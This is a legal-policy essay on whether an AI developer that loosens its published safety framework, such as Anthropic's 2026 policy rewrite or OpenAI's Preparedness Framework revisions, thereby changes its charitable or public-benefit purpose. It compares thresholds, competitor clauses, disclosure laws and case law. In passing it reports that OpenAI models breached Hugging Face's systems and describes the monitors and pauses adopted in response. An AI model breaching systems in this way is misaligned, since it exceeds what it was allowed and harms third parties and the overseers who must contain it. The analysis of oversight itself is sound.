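# Whether weakening an AI safety framework changes a charitable purpose

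## Safety frameworks, charitable purposes and public benefits

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published a rewritten version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks from those models. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a danger threshold and it could not put adequate protections in place first. The rewritten policy does not include that promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far, but note that the old promise had an escape clause in case competitors did not take similar precautions.

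Anthropic states its corporate purpose in a separate document, its certificate of incorporation, which is the legal document that creates a corporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This wording doesn't mention pausing or thresholds, so Anthropic could drop the promise without changing the purpose clause.

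Corporate law did not require Anthropic to notify or consult anyone outside its board about revising its safety framework. Amending the certificate of incorporation requires a stockholder vote, but revising a policy does not, and no court or attorney general had a role in the revision. Some newer laws require large developers to publish their frameworks, but they don't give anyone a veto.

That answer is less certain if the developer is a charity or is controlled by one. A charity's directors generally cannot put its money to a new purpose just by voting for one. So if a promise to stop at a danger threshold was part of what "benefiting humanity" meant for that organisation, deleting the promise might change its purpose as well as its policy. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is controlled by a charity and was rewriting its main safety document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI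 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic defended its revision by arguing that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". On this view, its purpose is the same and only the means have changed. That may well be true, but a developer could defend almost any loosening of its framework this way, so the argument can't by itself establish whether the purpose has changed.

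### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches them. These commitments are typically conditional. Anthropic's post *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which accompanied the policy's rewrite, describes the original policy as a set of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model.

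OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works in much the same way, with two thresholds. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. OpenAI also requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches "Critical", whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

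Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the earliest. California, New York and the European Union then borrowed the idea, and now require the largest developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded with a second document aimed at the legal requirements. When OpenAI (2026) published its version, the Frontier Governance Framework, it added that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond current law. A developer is freest to loosen those extra practices because no statute requires them.

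Developers also expect to revise these documents often. Anthropic calls its policy "voluntary" and a "living document", and the version history on its website lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Some of those revisions add oversight, and many are routine. A workable legal test has to allow most of them without a judge's approval.

### What makes a corporation charitable

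A nonprofit corporation may earn a surplus, but it has no owners who can take that surplus for themselves. It becomes a charity when it exists for a public purpose, such as relieving poverty or advancing science, and the law requires it to use its assets for that purpose, which is called its charitable purpose. If the charity closes, its remaining assets go to another charitable use, not to its founders or directors.

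The purpose clause in a certificate of incorporation states what the corporation exists to do. A charity's directors owe their loyalty to that purpose, and anyone arguing that they have strayed from it needs the clause to judge their conduct against. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, describes OpenAI's nonprofit status as in effect a contract with California and Delaware, under which it received benefits such as tax exemption and in return bound itself to a mission. "Contract" is a loose term for this arrangement, but it correctly conveys that there was an exchange.

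A purpose clause can be very broad. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Frazier points out that this could cover many activities and structures. He also notes that courts in both states may look at evidence outside the document when they decide whether an organisation has kept to its purpose. One of his examples is a 2019 podcast on which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the goal was for the technology to go well for the world, not for OpenAI to be the one to build it. A published safety framework might likewise help a court interpret a vague clause, but that would not make the framework part of the clause.

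If the directors of an ordinary company misbehave, its stockholders can sue because they own the company. A charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too indefinite for any one of them to bring a case. State law therefore allows the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, to investigate a charity and take its directors to court. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". That may include people not yet born.

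One public official may not be able to represent all of humanity well. Frazier thinks that state attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold companies to account. The OpenAI restructuring is some evidence against him. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent more than a year on her review, hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and coordinated with her counterpart in California before she allowed the deal with conditions. But that was a huge public transaction, and a few sentences deleted from a policy document are much easier to miss.

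### What a benefit corporation is

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public benefit named in its certificate. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, calls this a public benefit corporation, or PBC. (California's "nonprofit public benefit corporation" is a kind of charity.) Under the Delaware rule that Frazier quotes, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit.

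Despite its charitable-sounding name, a PBC isn't structured as a charity. Its owners can sell their shares, collect dividends and divide whatever is left if the company winds down. Nothing dedicates its assets to the public, and the three-way balancing rule doesn't put the public benefit first. Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book on the form, and Tyler Whitmer, an organiser of the campaign against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, stress this point in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (2025). They write that Delaware law permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose, and that even directors appointed by a nonprofit may do so. They were arguing for one side, and wrote before the final terms existed, but the balancing rule does read as they say.

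The public benefit corporation (PBC) form mainly permits directors to consider more than shareholders' financial interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter's directors, who he thinks could not have turned down Elon Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have weighed that worry against the money. The other experts in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* are more cautious. They think a company has wide leeway to decide for itself whether it is benefiting society, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell expects the real test to come when the public benefit gets expensive.

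This question does not arise for a developer that is an ordinary company, because it has no public purpose to abandon. Google DeepMind has a safety framework, but its parent is a conventional corporation with no charitable assets and no public benefit that its directors have to balance. Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, but the motto had no legal force. If such a company loosens its framework, it may still face problems under disclosure laws or claims from investors who say it misled them.

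### How OpenAI and Anthropic fit these forms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charitable Delaware nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the charity has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives both the same mission. When the deal closed, the Foundation held only 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from special rights. Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from the campaign that Whitmer helped to organise, notes that the Foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive.

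When the structure took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, and another was due to leave the company's board within a year. Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews safety practice across both bodies and can halt the release of a model. A decision about OpenAI's safety framework can therefore come before a charity's committee, and the committee's members owe their duty to the charitable purpose.

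The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of interests in the company it is supposed to restrain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives their value at the end of 2025. A looser safety framework that speeds up sales could therefore make the Foundation richer and give it more to spend on good works. It is hard to say whether that would serve its purpose, which concerns how AI turns out and not how much money the Foundation has.

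Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no parent charity, and its stock has traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, is meant to keep it to its mission. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust holds a single special share, Class T, which elects four of the seven directors. Another special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, on which the trust's share carries no vote.

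How independent this makes the board is open to dispute. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's account of the filing, reports that the trust chooses three directors outright and nominates a seventh, whose appointment needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a long reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust also has some say over safety policy. Since April 2026, it has been able to request outside review of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes about its models. But unlike an attorney general, whose power over a charity comes from the state, the trustees get their powers from Anthropic's own documents.

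### Five ways to classify a revision

When a developer loosens its framework, the revision could in principle fall into any of five categories, and the category determines who has to agree to it.

- *Policy change.* The directors revise the framework by their own decision, without amending the certificate or asking anyone outside. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its model evaluations from three months to six, and it is hard to see that as anything else.
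- *Deviation.* A court changes the terms on which a charity administers a gift or trust, while the purpose stays the same. The usual case is a donor's instruction that has come to obstruct the donor's own aim, such as a rule that an endowment may hold only railway bonds.
- *Purpose amendment.* The corporation formally rewrites its purpose clause, with whatever votes, notices and consents the law and the certificate demand. Charities and benefit corporations can both do this, by different routes.
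- *Cy pres.* The name comes from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". A court redirects charitable assets to a similar purpose after the original one has failed, as when a fund exists to treat a disease that nobody catches any more. It has no application to a benefit corporation's own assets, which are not charitable to begin with.
- *Change of purpose in practice.* The certificate stays as it was, but the corporation in fact pursues a different end. Nobody files an amendment or votes on a new purpose, so anyone who thinks it has happened must prove it from what the corporation did, and a weakened safety framework would be one piece of the evidence.

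## How developers have loosened their frameworks, and what disclosure laws require

OpenAI has replaced its Preparedness Framework once, in April 2025, and announced in August 2026 that it would revise it again. Anthropic made the largest revision to its own framework in February 2026. OpenAI's 2025 revision loosened some parts of its framework and strengthened others. Anyone arguing that a charity had abandoned its purpose would have to compare the old and new wording and identify particular promises that were removed.

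### A narrower scope

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself. In version 2, OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and most of the old autonomy category, into new "Research Categories". OpenAI promises to study these risks but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them.

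OpenAI removed persuasion almost entirely from version 2 of its framework. In 2023 it had set the Critical level at a model that could "convince almost anyone" to act against their natural interest, and called this a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. In a worked example, if a newly trained model scored "high" on persuasion, OpenAI would hold back its release until safeguards brought the score down to "medium", and would protect the model against theft by foreign disinformation groups. Version 2 would require no action for the same score.

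OpenAI says it now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with older tools) and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers need a society-wide response. Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and to monitor for violations after release.

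Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepts that society has to respond to persuasive AI but doesn't think that excuses OpenAI, and he points to the old Critical threshold. His objection seems right, within limits. Today's influence operations may well fail the five criteria, but a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would plausibly meet them.

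OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. The document covers "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks that the EU's code of practice singles out. It also counts smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. So its scope is wider in some places, although OpenAI wrote it for a narrower purpose. Its coverage of manipulation is thin, though. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets out no capability tiers, and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

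### Thresholds that moved in both directions

OpenAI also redrew the lines within the categories it kept. The Critical line matters most, because it restricts development as well as release.

| Risk | Critical in December 2023 | Critical in April 2025 | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | Model finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Model does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |
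| Biological weapons | Triggers include helping "anyone" to make a known weapon | That trigger is gone; highly dangerous new agents and automated production remain | Looser |
| AI research | Model does AI research fully autonomously, such as finding a twofold gain in computing efficiency | Superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time, sustained for months | Looser |

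Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model that enabled a complete amateur to make a known biological weapon was Critical, so OpenAI could not develop it further unless safeguards brought the risk down. In version 2, helping novices make known weapons is only High, which restricts release but not development. According to OpenAI's change log, High is for capabilities that increase existing dangers, and Critical is for those that create unprecedented ones. By that definition, making a known weapon available to many more people increases an existing danger. The scheme is coherent, but it still permits development that the 2023 framework restricted.

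The April 2025 revision, by contrast, made the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities easier to cross, which may have affected how OpenAI classified its Astra model. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated the model as Critical because it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. The 2023 test covered "all software projects", and perhaps no model would ever pass it. Astra might still have qualified under an alternative test in both versions, which concerned novel attacks carried out from start to finish. Even so, the easier threshold counts against treating the revision as a plain retreat.

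### From a score to a judgement

The best-known change is to the rule for releasing models. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would deploy only models with a "post-mitigation score" of medium or below. Version 2 replaced that limit with the "sufficiently minimize" rule for High models. Fortune described this as a new willingness to release "high risk" models.

That is accurate about the labels but overstates the change. The old score was assigned after accounting for safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if its protections lowered the score enough. In 2023, OpenAI suggested that limiting access to trusted parties might be sufficient.

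The main change was to the method. Under the 2023 rules, staff were to run the same tests on the model with and without its safeguards and see what level each version reached. OpenAI now calls rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". Instead, the Safety Advisory Group examines how someone could cause the harm, which safeguard would stop them, and how well that safeguard works. This is probably better engineering, since a model that refuses to help a tester may still help someone with a cleverer prompt. But it is harder for an outsider to check whether a risk is "sufficiently" small than whether a score is above a threshold.

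*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, was similarly mixed. It judged the structure more sensible than before and the coverage of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) much improved, especially for models that OpenAI uses internally. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the safeguard sections generally gave no required level of assurance.

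### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 2 also includes a clause that was not in the 2023 version. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

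OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The reasoning is that OpenAI's precautions prevent less harm once a rival has released a dangerous capability. Fortune read the clause as meaning that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one first. The text refers to adjusting safeguards, not abandoning them, but safeguards that are "more protective" than a rival's could still be weak if the rival has almost none. The test of overall risk also becomes easier to pass as the rival makes the world more dangerous.

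OpenAI's framework also takes competitors into account in ordinary releases, though this provision has attracted less attention. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for such a release, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of other companies. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly, so the company could give some weight to a rival's carelessness without invoking the special clause.

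Anthropic's old policy had a similar escape clause. The default was to pause, but Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it committed to acknowledging the overall level of risk and pressing the US government for regulation.

Version 3.0 reversed that order. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, which in a close race could be most of the time. It separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moved some of the strictest measures to the second list. In return, it promised regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. Outsiders should therefore learn more about its models than before, but reporting a danger does not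 commit Anthropic to stopping because of it. This is the clearest removal of a commitment among the revisions discussed here.

### Weaker checks and more paperwork

Some of OpenAI's 2025 changes concern who checks its work. In 2023, OpenAI had promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its evaluations, that it would hold safety drills at least yearly, that the team running the tests would report to the board every month, and that the board would receive documents without having to ask.

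Under version 2, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It has "deprioritized" drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards. Version 2 also drops the monthly report. The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but version 2 omits the earlier line about providing them without being asked.

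OpenAI added other checks at the same time. Staff now write one report on each covered model's capabilities and another on the planned safeguards. The company promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major releases. Employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and OpenAI commits to investigating reports that it has broken its own policy. These checks don't replace a compulsory outside audit, but they do create more records for anyone who later has the power to demand documents.

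OpenAI has since gone well beyond the "when available and feasible" wording of its 2025 framework. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give "deep access" to its internal systems to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. However, this access rests on separate agreements, which the framework would not require OpenAI to renew.

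### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

Axios called OpenAI's planned revision of its framework a rewrite, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used the milder word "evolve". The paper came after some of OpenAI's models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical.

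The measures in that announcement all tightened OpenAI's practice. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It required stronger isolation for research systems that run model-written code. For models at or above a set capability, automated monitors now had to watch all reinforcement learning and testing with tools. Staff had to pause suspicious activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

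OpenAI does not seem to have published version 3 of its Preparedness Framework by 18 November 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The listing on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November includes an updated specification of how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model can move from research to internal use and then to the public, and says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That is softer than version 2, which gives the group a set role in every covered release, but a blog post covering many kinds of decision is weak evidence that the rule has changed.

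The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it had no Critical models and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before it had one. Astra then became Critical with the April 2025 text apparently still in place. It would be too strong to call this a breach, since OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise. Version 2 also has a firmer rule, which requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Some Astra training continued in August under the new controls while other work stayed paused. OpenAI can reply that it had specified the safeguards but hadn't yet added them to the framework, and version 2 doesn't require it to write them in any particular place. Still, some of the rules OpenAI applies to its most dangerous models are now in blog posts, which it can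 change even less formally than a framework.

### Who approves a revision

OpenAI called the framework a "living document" and left amendments to management in both versions. Under the 2023 procedure, a team that wanted a change had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group assessed the case and OpenAI's leadership decided, though the board could reverse the decision. Version 2 keeps this sequence but no longer requires evidence for and against the change, and it adds a review at least once a year.

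"Leadership" here means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group. So the chief executive can loosen the framework, and the directors' role is to notice and object. OpenAI's legal department is in charge of updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation "for oversight", but does not say that the committee must approve them.

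Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had stricter rules for revisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On paper, then, Anthropic, which no charity controlled, required a board vote on revisions that the charity-controlled company did not require.

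These amendment clauses count against treating a framework as part of a corporation's purpose, since corporations don't let their chief executive revise the purpose clause every year. But OpenAI has also tied the framework to its mission. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty" (its legal duty to act for someone else's benefit) was to humanity, and presented the framework as one part of its effort to make the technology safe. Version 2 drops the reference to fiduciary duty, but opens with the mission and commits OpenAI to "safely developing and deploying" its models to pursue that mission. A critic could cite those passages to show that the mission includes some protection against catastrophe, but not that it includes any particular threshold.

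### What the disclosure laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can change the framework before explaining why. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish, ignores its own framework or makes misleading statements about it. The act does not give the attorney general power to reject a justification because it is weak.

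New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's text, and like California's law, it requires developers that materially modify their frameworks to publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months and record each update in a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. It must also give the EU's AI Office access to the updated framework within five business days. The public may get only a summary, and OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as such a summary for European purposes. The code also requires the framework to stay "state-of-the-art", so a developer that lowered its safeguards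 too far could fall out of compliance however well it explained the change.

All three sets of rules have a gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic each keep their compliance document separate from their main framework. OpenAI has promised a public changelog within 30 days for material updates to its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. If it deleted a practice that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it would probably not have to publish a justification under SB 53, unless the deletion also changed something in the compliance document or made one of its public statements misleading. The same would apply to Anthropic's pause commitment. Promises like these are the most likely to matter in a dispute about charitable purpose, but the disclosure laws are least likely to cover them.

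### Whether these laws displace charity law

A developer could still argue from these laws that a revision meeting the disclosure rules is ordinary policy, and that the developer owes nobody anything further. Legislators knew that companies would revise their frameworks, told them to do so regularly, and added only duties to publish and explain. If they had thought that loosening a framework needed a judge's permission, they could have written that into the law.

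The first half of this argument is sound, because the laws are good evidence that revising a framework is normal and that a revision isn't suspect merely because it makes some rule less strict. The second half doesn't follow. The duties in SB 53 depend on a developer's computing power and revenue, and they are the same for Google, which has no charitable purpose, as for a company that a charity controls. Since the legislature ignored corporate form, it was not deciding what charities may do with their assets. SB 53 also provides that its duties add to those under other laws and do not relieve anyone of them, which comes close to answering the argument directly. A European code has no bearing on what a Delaware certificate of incorporation permits.

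A charity must report its spending to the tax authorities, but accurately reporting money spent on the wrong purpose doesn't make the spending lawful, and it makes the misuse easier to prove. The justifications required by SB 53 could work in the same way, because a developer that weakens the framework the law requires must publish its reasons within a month. A statement that a safeguard no longer works would help the directors defend the change, while a statement that a competitor was about to ship first would be awkward for a charity whose mission is to benefit humanity. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he called a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, both enforces SB 53 and supervises charities, so his office would consider the justification under both laws.

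## When a change of means becomes a change of purpose

A charity accused of abandoning its purpose by weakening its safety framework would probably reply that only the means had changed. A court judging this reply would begin with the purpose clause. The clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic contain very little about safety.

### What the purpose clauses contain

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the charity's first certificate of incorporation, dated December 2015. OpenAI had replaced the purpose clause by April 2025, when Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quoted the newer wording to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the mission stated in Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate is identical to the charity's. Anthropic's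 wording comes from its share registration filing.

| Corporation | Central words of the purpose | Is safety named? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2015 | "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" | No |
| OpenAI Foundation, current mission | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Not in these words |
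| OpenAI Group, since October 2025 | The same mission | Not in the mission, but a separate provision covers safety decisions |
| Anthropic | To develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Only as a manner of acting ("responsibly") |

The 2015 clause adds that the technology "will benefit the public". It also includes a method: OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". So the drafters knew how to put a method into a purpose clause, with a qualification that allowed departures from it, but they included no such method for safety.

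OpenAI's current mission names an outcome and at most implies safety. That is a fair implication, because a technology that killed a large part of humanity would not benefit all of it. The Delaware Department of Justice made safety explicit when it announced the end of its review, using the phrase "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology" to describe the mission. On that reading, safety is a way of pursuing the outcome. But the announcement presents this as OpenAI's mission since its incorporation in 2015, and the 2015 certificate does not contain the phrase. The announcement is therefore better evidence of how a regulator understands the purpose than of the clause's exact words.

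OpenAI Group's certificate requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This exempts those decisions from the usual balancing of interests, but it doesn't make safety an end. Not for Private Gain (2026) calls this requirement the most important concession that the attorneys general obtained. The directors presumably have to justify a revised safety framework by the mission alone, but the mission's wording doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

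Anthropic's clause includes the adverb "responsibly" and makes developing AI part of the purpose itself. The central words of OpenAI's current mission don't include developing AI in the purpose, so OpenAI could arguably stop building models and pursue the same purpose in some other way. Anthropic would find it much harder to stop permanently and still pursue its purpose. But Anthropic's assets are not charitable, so what follows applies to Anthropic only by analogy.

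### The argument that weakening changes the purpose

A critic of a loosened framework could argue like this:

1. The charity's purpose includes developing AI safely.
2. The safety framework is the charity's own statement of what safe development requires.
3. If the charity drops one of those requirements and keeps the purpose clause, it is pursuing a different end under the old words.

OpenAI's own documents give considerable support to the claim that its purpose includes safety. In the 2017 registration, signed under penalty of perjury, it told the attorney general that it "wants to help the world build safe AI technology". OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the founding contract of an affiliate, opens with a notice that the company exists to advance the mission of "ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence is developed". In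 OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers described the mission in one place as ensuring that the technology benefits humanity and in another as "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity".

These statements show that avoiding catastrophe is relevant to OpenAI's purpose, which few would dispute, but not how much risk that purpose allows. The same letter counts free access to ChatGPT as progress on the mission, and warns that if OpenAI can't compete, the technology may end up with companies that have no charitable mission. A director who sincerely believes that warning could accept more danger while pursuing the same purpose. The critic's argument requires a purpose that includes a particular standard of safety, and the quoted statements don't set one.

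The framework can't supply the standard by itself, though the idea isn't far-fetched, since OpenAI presented the framework as part of its mission. If every rule in the framework were part of the purpose, making a rule stricter would also change the purpose. OpenAI would then have needed a judge's permission to tighten its cyberattack threshold in April 2025, which is absurd. The critic can answer that the purpose sets a minimum, so only reductions matter. But nothing in the framework distinguishes the rules that make up the minimum from those that go beyond it, so the minimum has to come from somewhere else.

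The agreement with the California Attorney General is also evidence against equating the framework with the mission. It preserves the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". If the thresholds fully stated what the mission requires, the committee would have no reason to use that power.

The last step, inferring a different purpose from a dropped requirement, is only sometimes right. A charity can abandon its purpose without changing the wording of its purpose clause. But it can also drop a requirement because it has found a better one, as OpenAI claimed when it stopped scoring models after safeguards. Anyone making this inference has to know why the requirement was dropped and what replaced it.

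### The argument that a framework is only a means

The developer's argument also has three steps:

1. A corporation's purpose is fixed by its governing documents.
2. A safety framework is a choice of means, which the corporation always expected to revise.
3. Changing the means leaves the end as it was.

The developer could cite *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles*, a property tax exemption case. The Supreme Court of California ruled that a charity's "manner of operation", and its past or present use of its property, were "wholly immaterial" to whether it had permanently dedicated its assets to exempt purposes. A court must ordinarily decide that question from the articles of incorporation (California's name for the certificate). On this approach, nothing OpenAI wrote in a framework could add to its purpose.

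However, the court had to decide whether the charity would be free to divert its assets one day, which decades of good behaviour couldn't settle. A dispute about a safety framework would instead be over what "benefits all of humanity" means, and the text gives little guidance on that. One can consistently hold that conduct can't replace a purpose clause but can help a court interpret one.

A framework can be revised, but the power to revise it is separate from the limits on what the corporation may become, and the developer's argument conflates the two. A hospital's directors can rewrite its surgical rules whenever they like, but it doesn't follow that they can rewrite them so that nobody receives surgery.

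The weakest point is the claim that changing the means never affects the end. A lifeboat charity, for example, may replace its boats with faster ones or with helicopters. But if it sells the boats and buys nothing that can reach a drowning sailor, it has given up on rescue, even if its certificate still names rescue as its purpose. Some means are so necessary that dropping them without a substitute abandons the end. Not for Private Gain quotes a test that is consistent with this from *Oberly v. Kirby*, Delaware's leading case on charitable corporations, under which an action posing "a palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is ultra vires, meaning beyond the powers that its certificate gives it.

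It is harder to say which parts of a safety framework are necessary in this sense. Probably no single threshold is, because developers set their thresholds in different places, and one that sets its threshold for cyberattacks a little higher than another's has not stopped trying to benefit humanity. An organisation that builds these systems itself does seem to need some way of finding out whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and some willingness to act on the answer. The requirement is stronger for OpenAI because its mission is to "ensure" an outcome. A charity can't ensure much about a technology without checking its dangers, and ensuring an outcome is a larger commitment than promoting it.

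### Building the technology is a means too

The distinction between ends and means can also weaken the developer's case. The usual defence of a looser framework is that a developer must keep up with less careful competitors. That defence treats staying at the frontier as part of the purpose, and *Not for Private Gain* argues that for OpenAI it isn't. According to the paper, OpenAI builds AGI as one way of making AGI go well, and making it go well takes priority over building it when the two conflict.

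The OpenAI Charter, the company's published principles, partly supports them. It treats the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI helps others to reach the outcome. In it, OpenAI also promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) concedes that this promise is not in OpenAI Group's certificate, which weakens its legal force. But the promise shows that OpenAI once thought its purpose could require it to stop competing to build AGI.

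Some evidence also supports OpenAI. The same Charter states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI went further in its 2025 letter to California, describing the mission of both the charity and the new company as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". Replacing "ensure" with "develop" makes building the technology part of the purpose, so a pause looks more like a failure to pursue it. However, the agreement signed five months later refers to the mission as codified in the certificate, so the verb that applies is "ensure".

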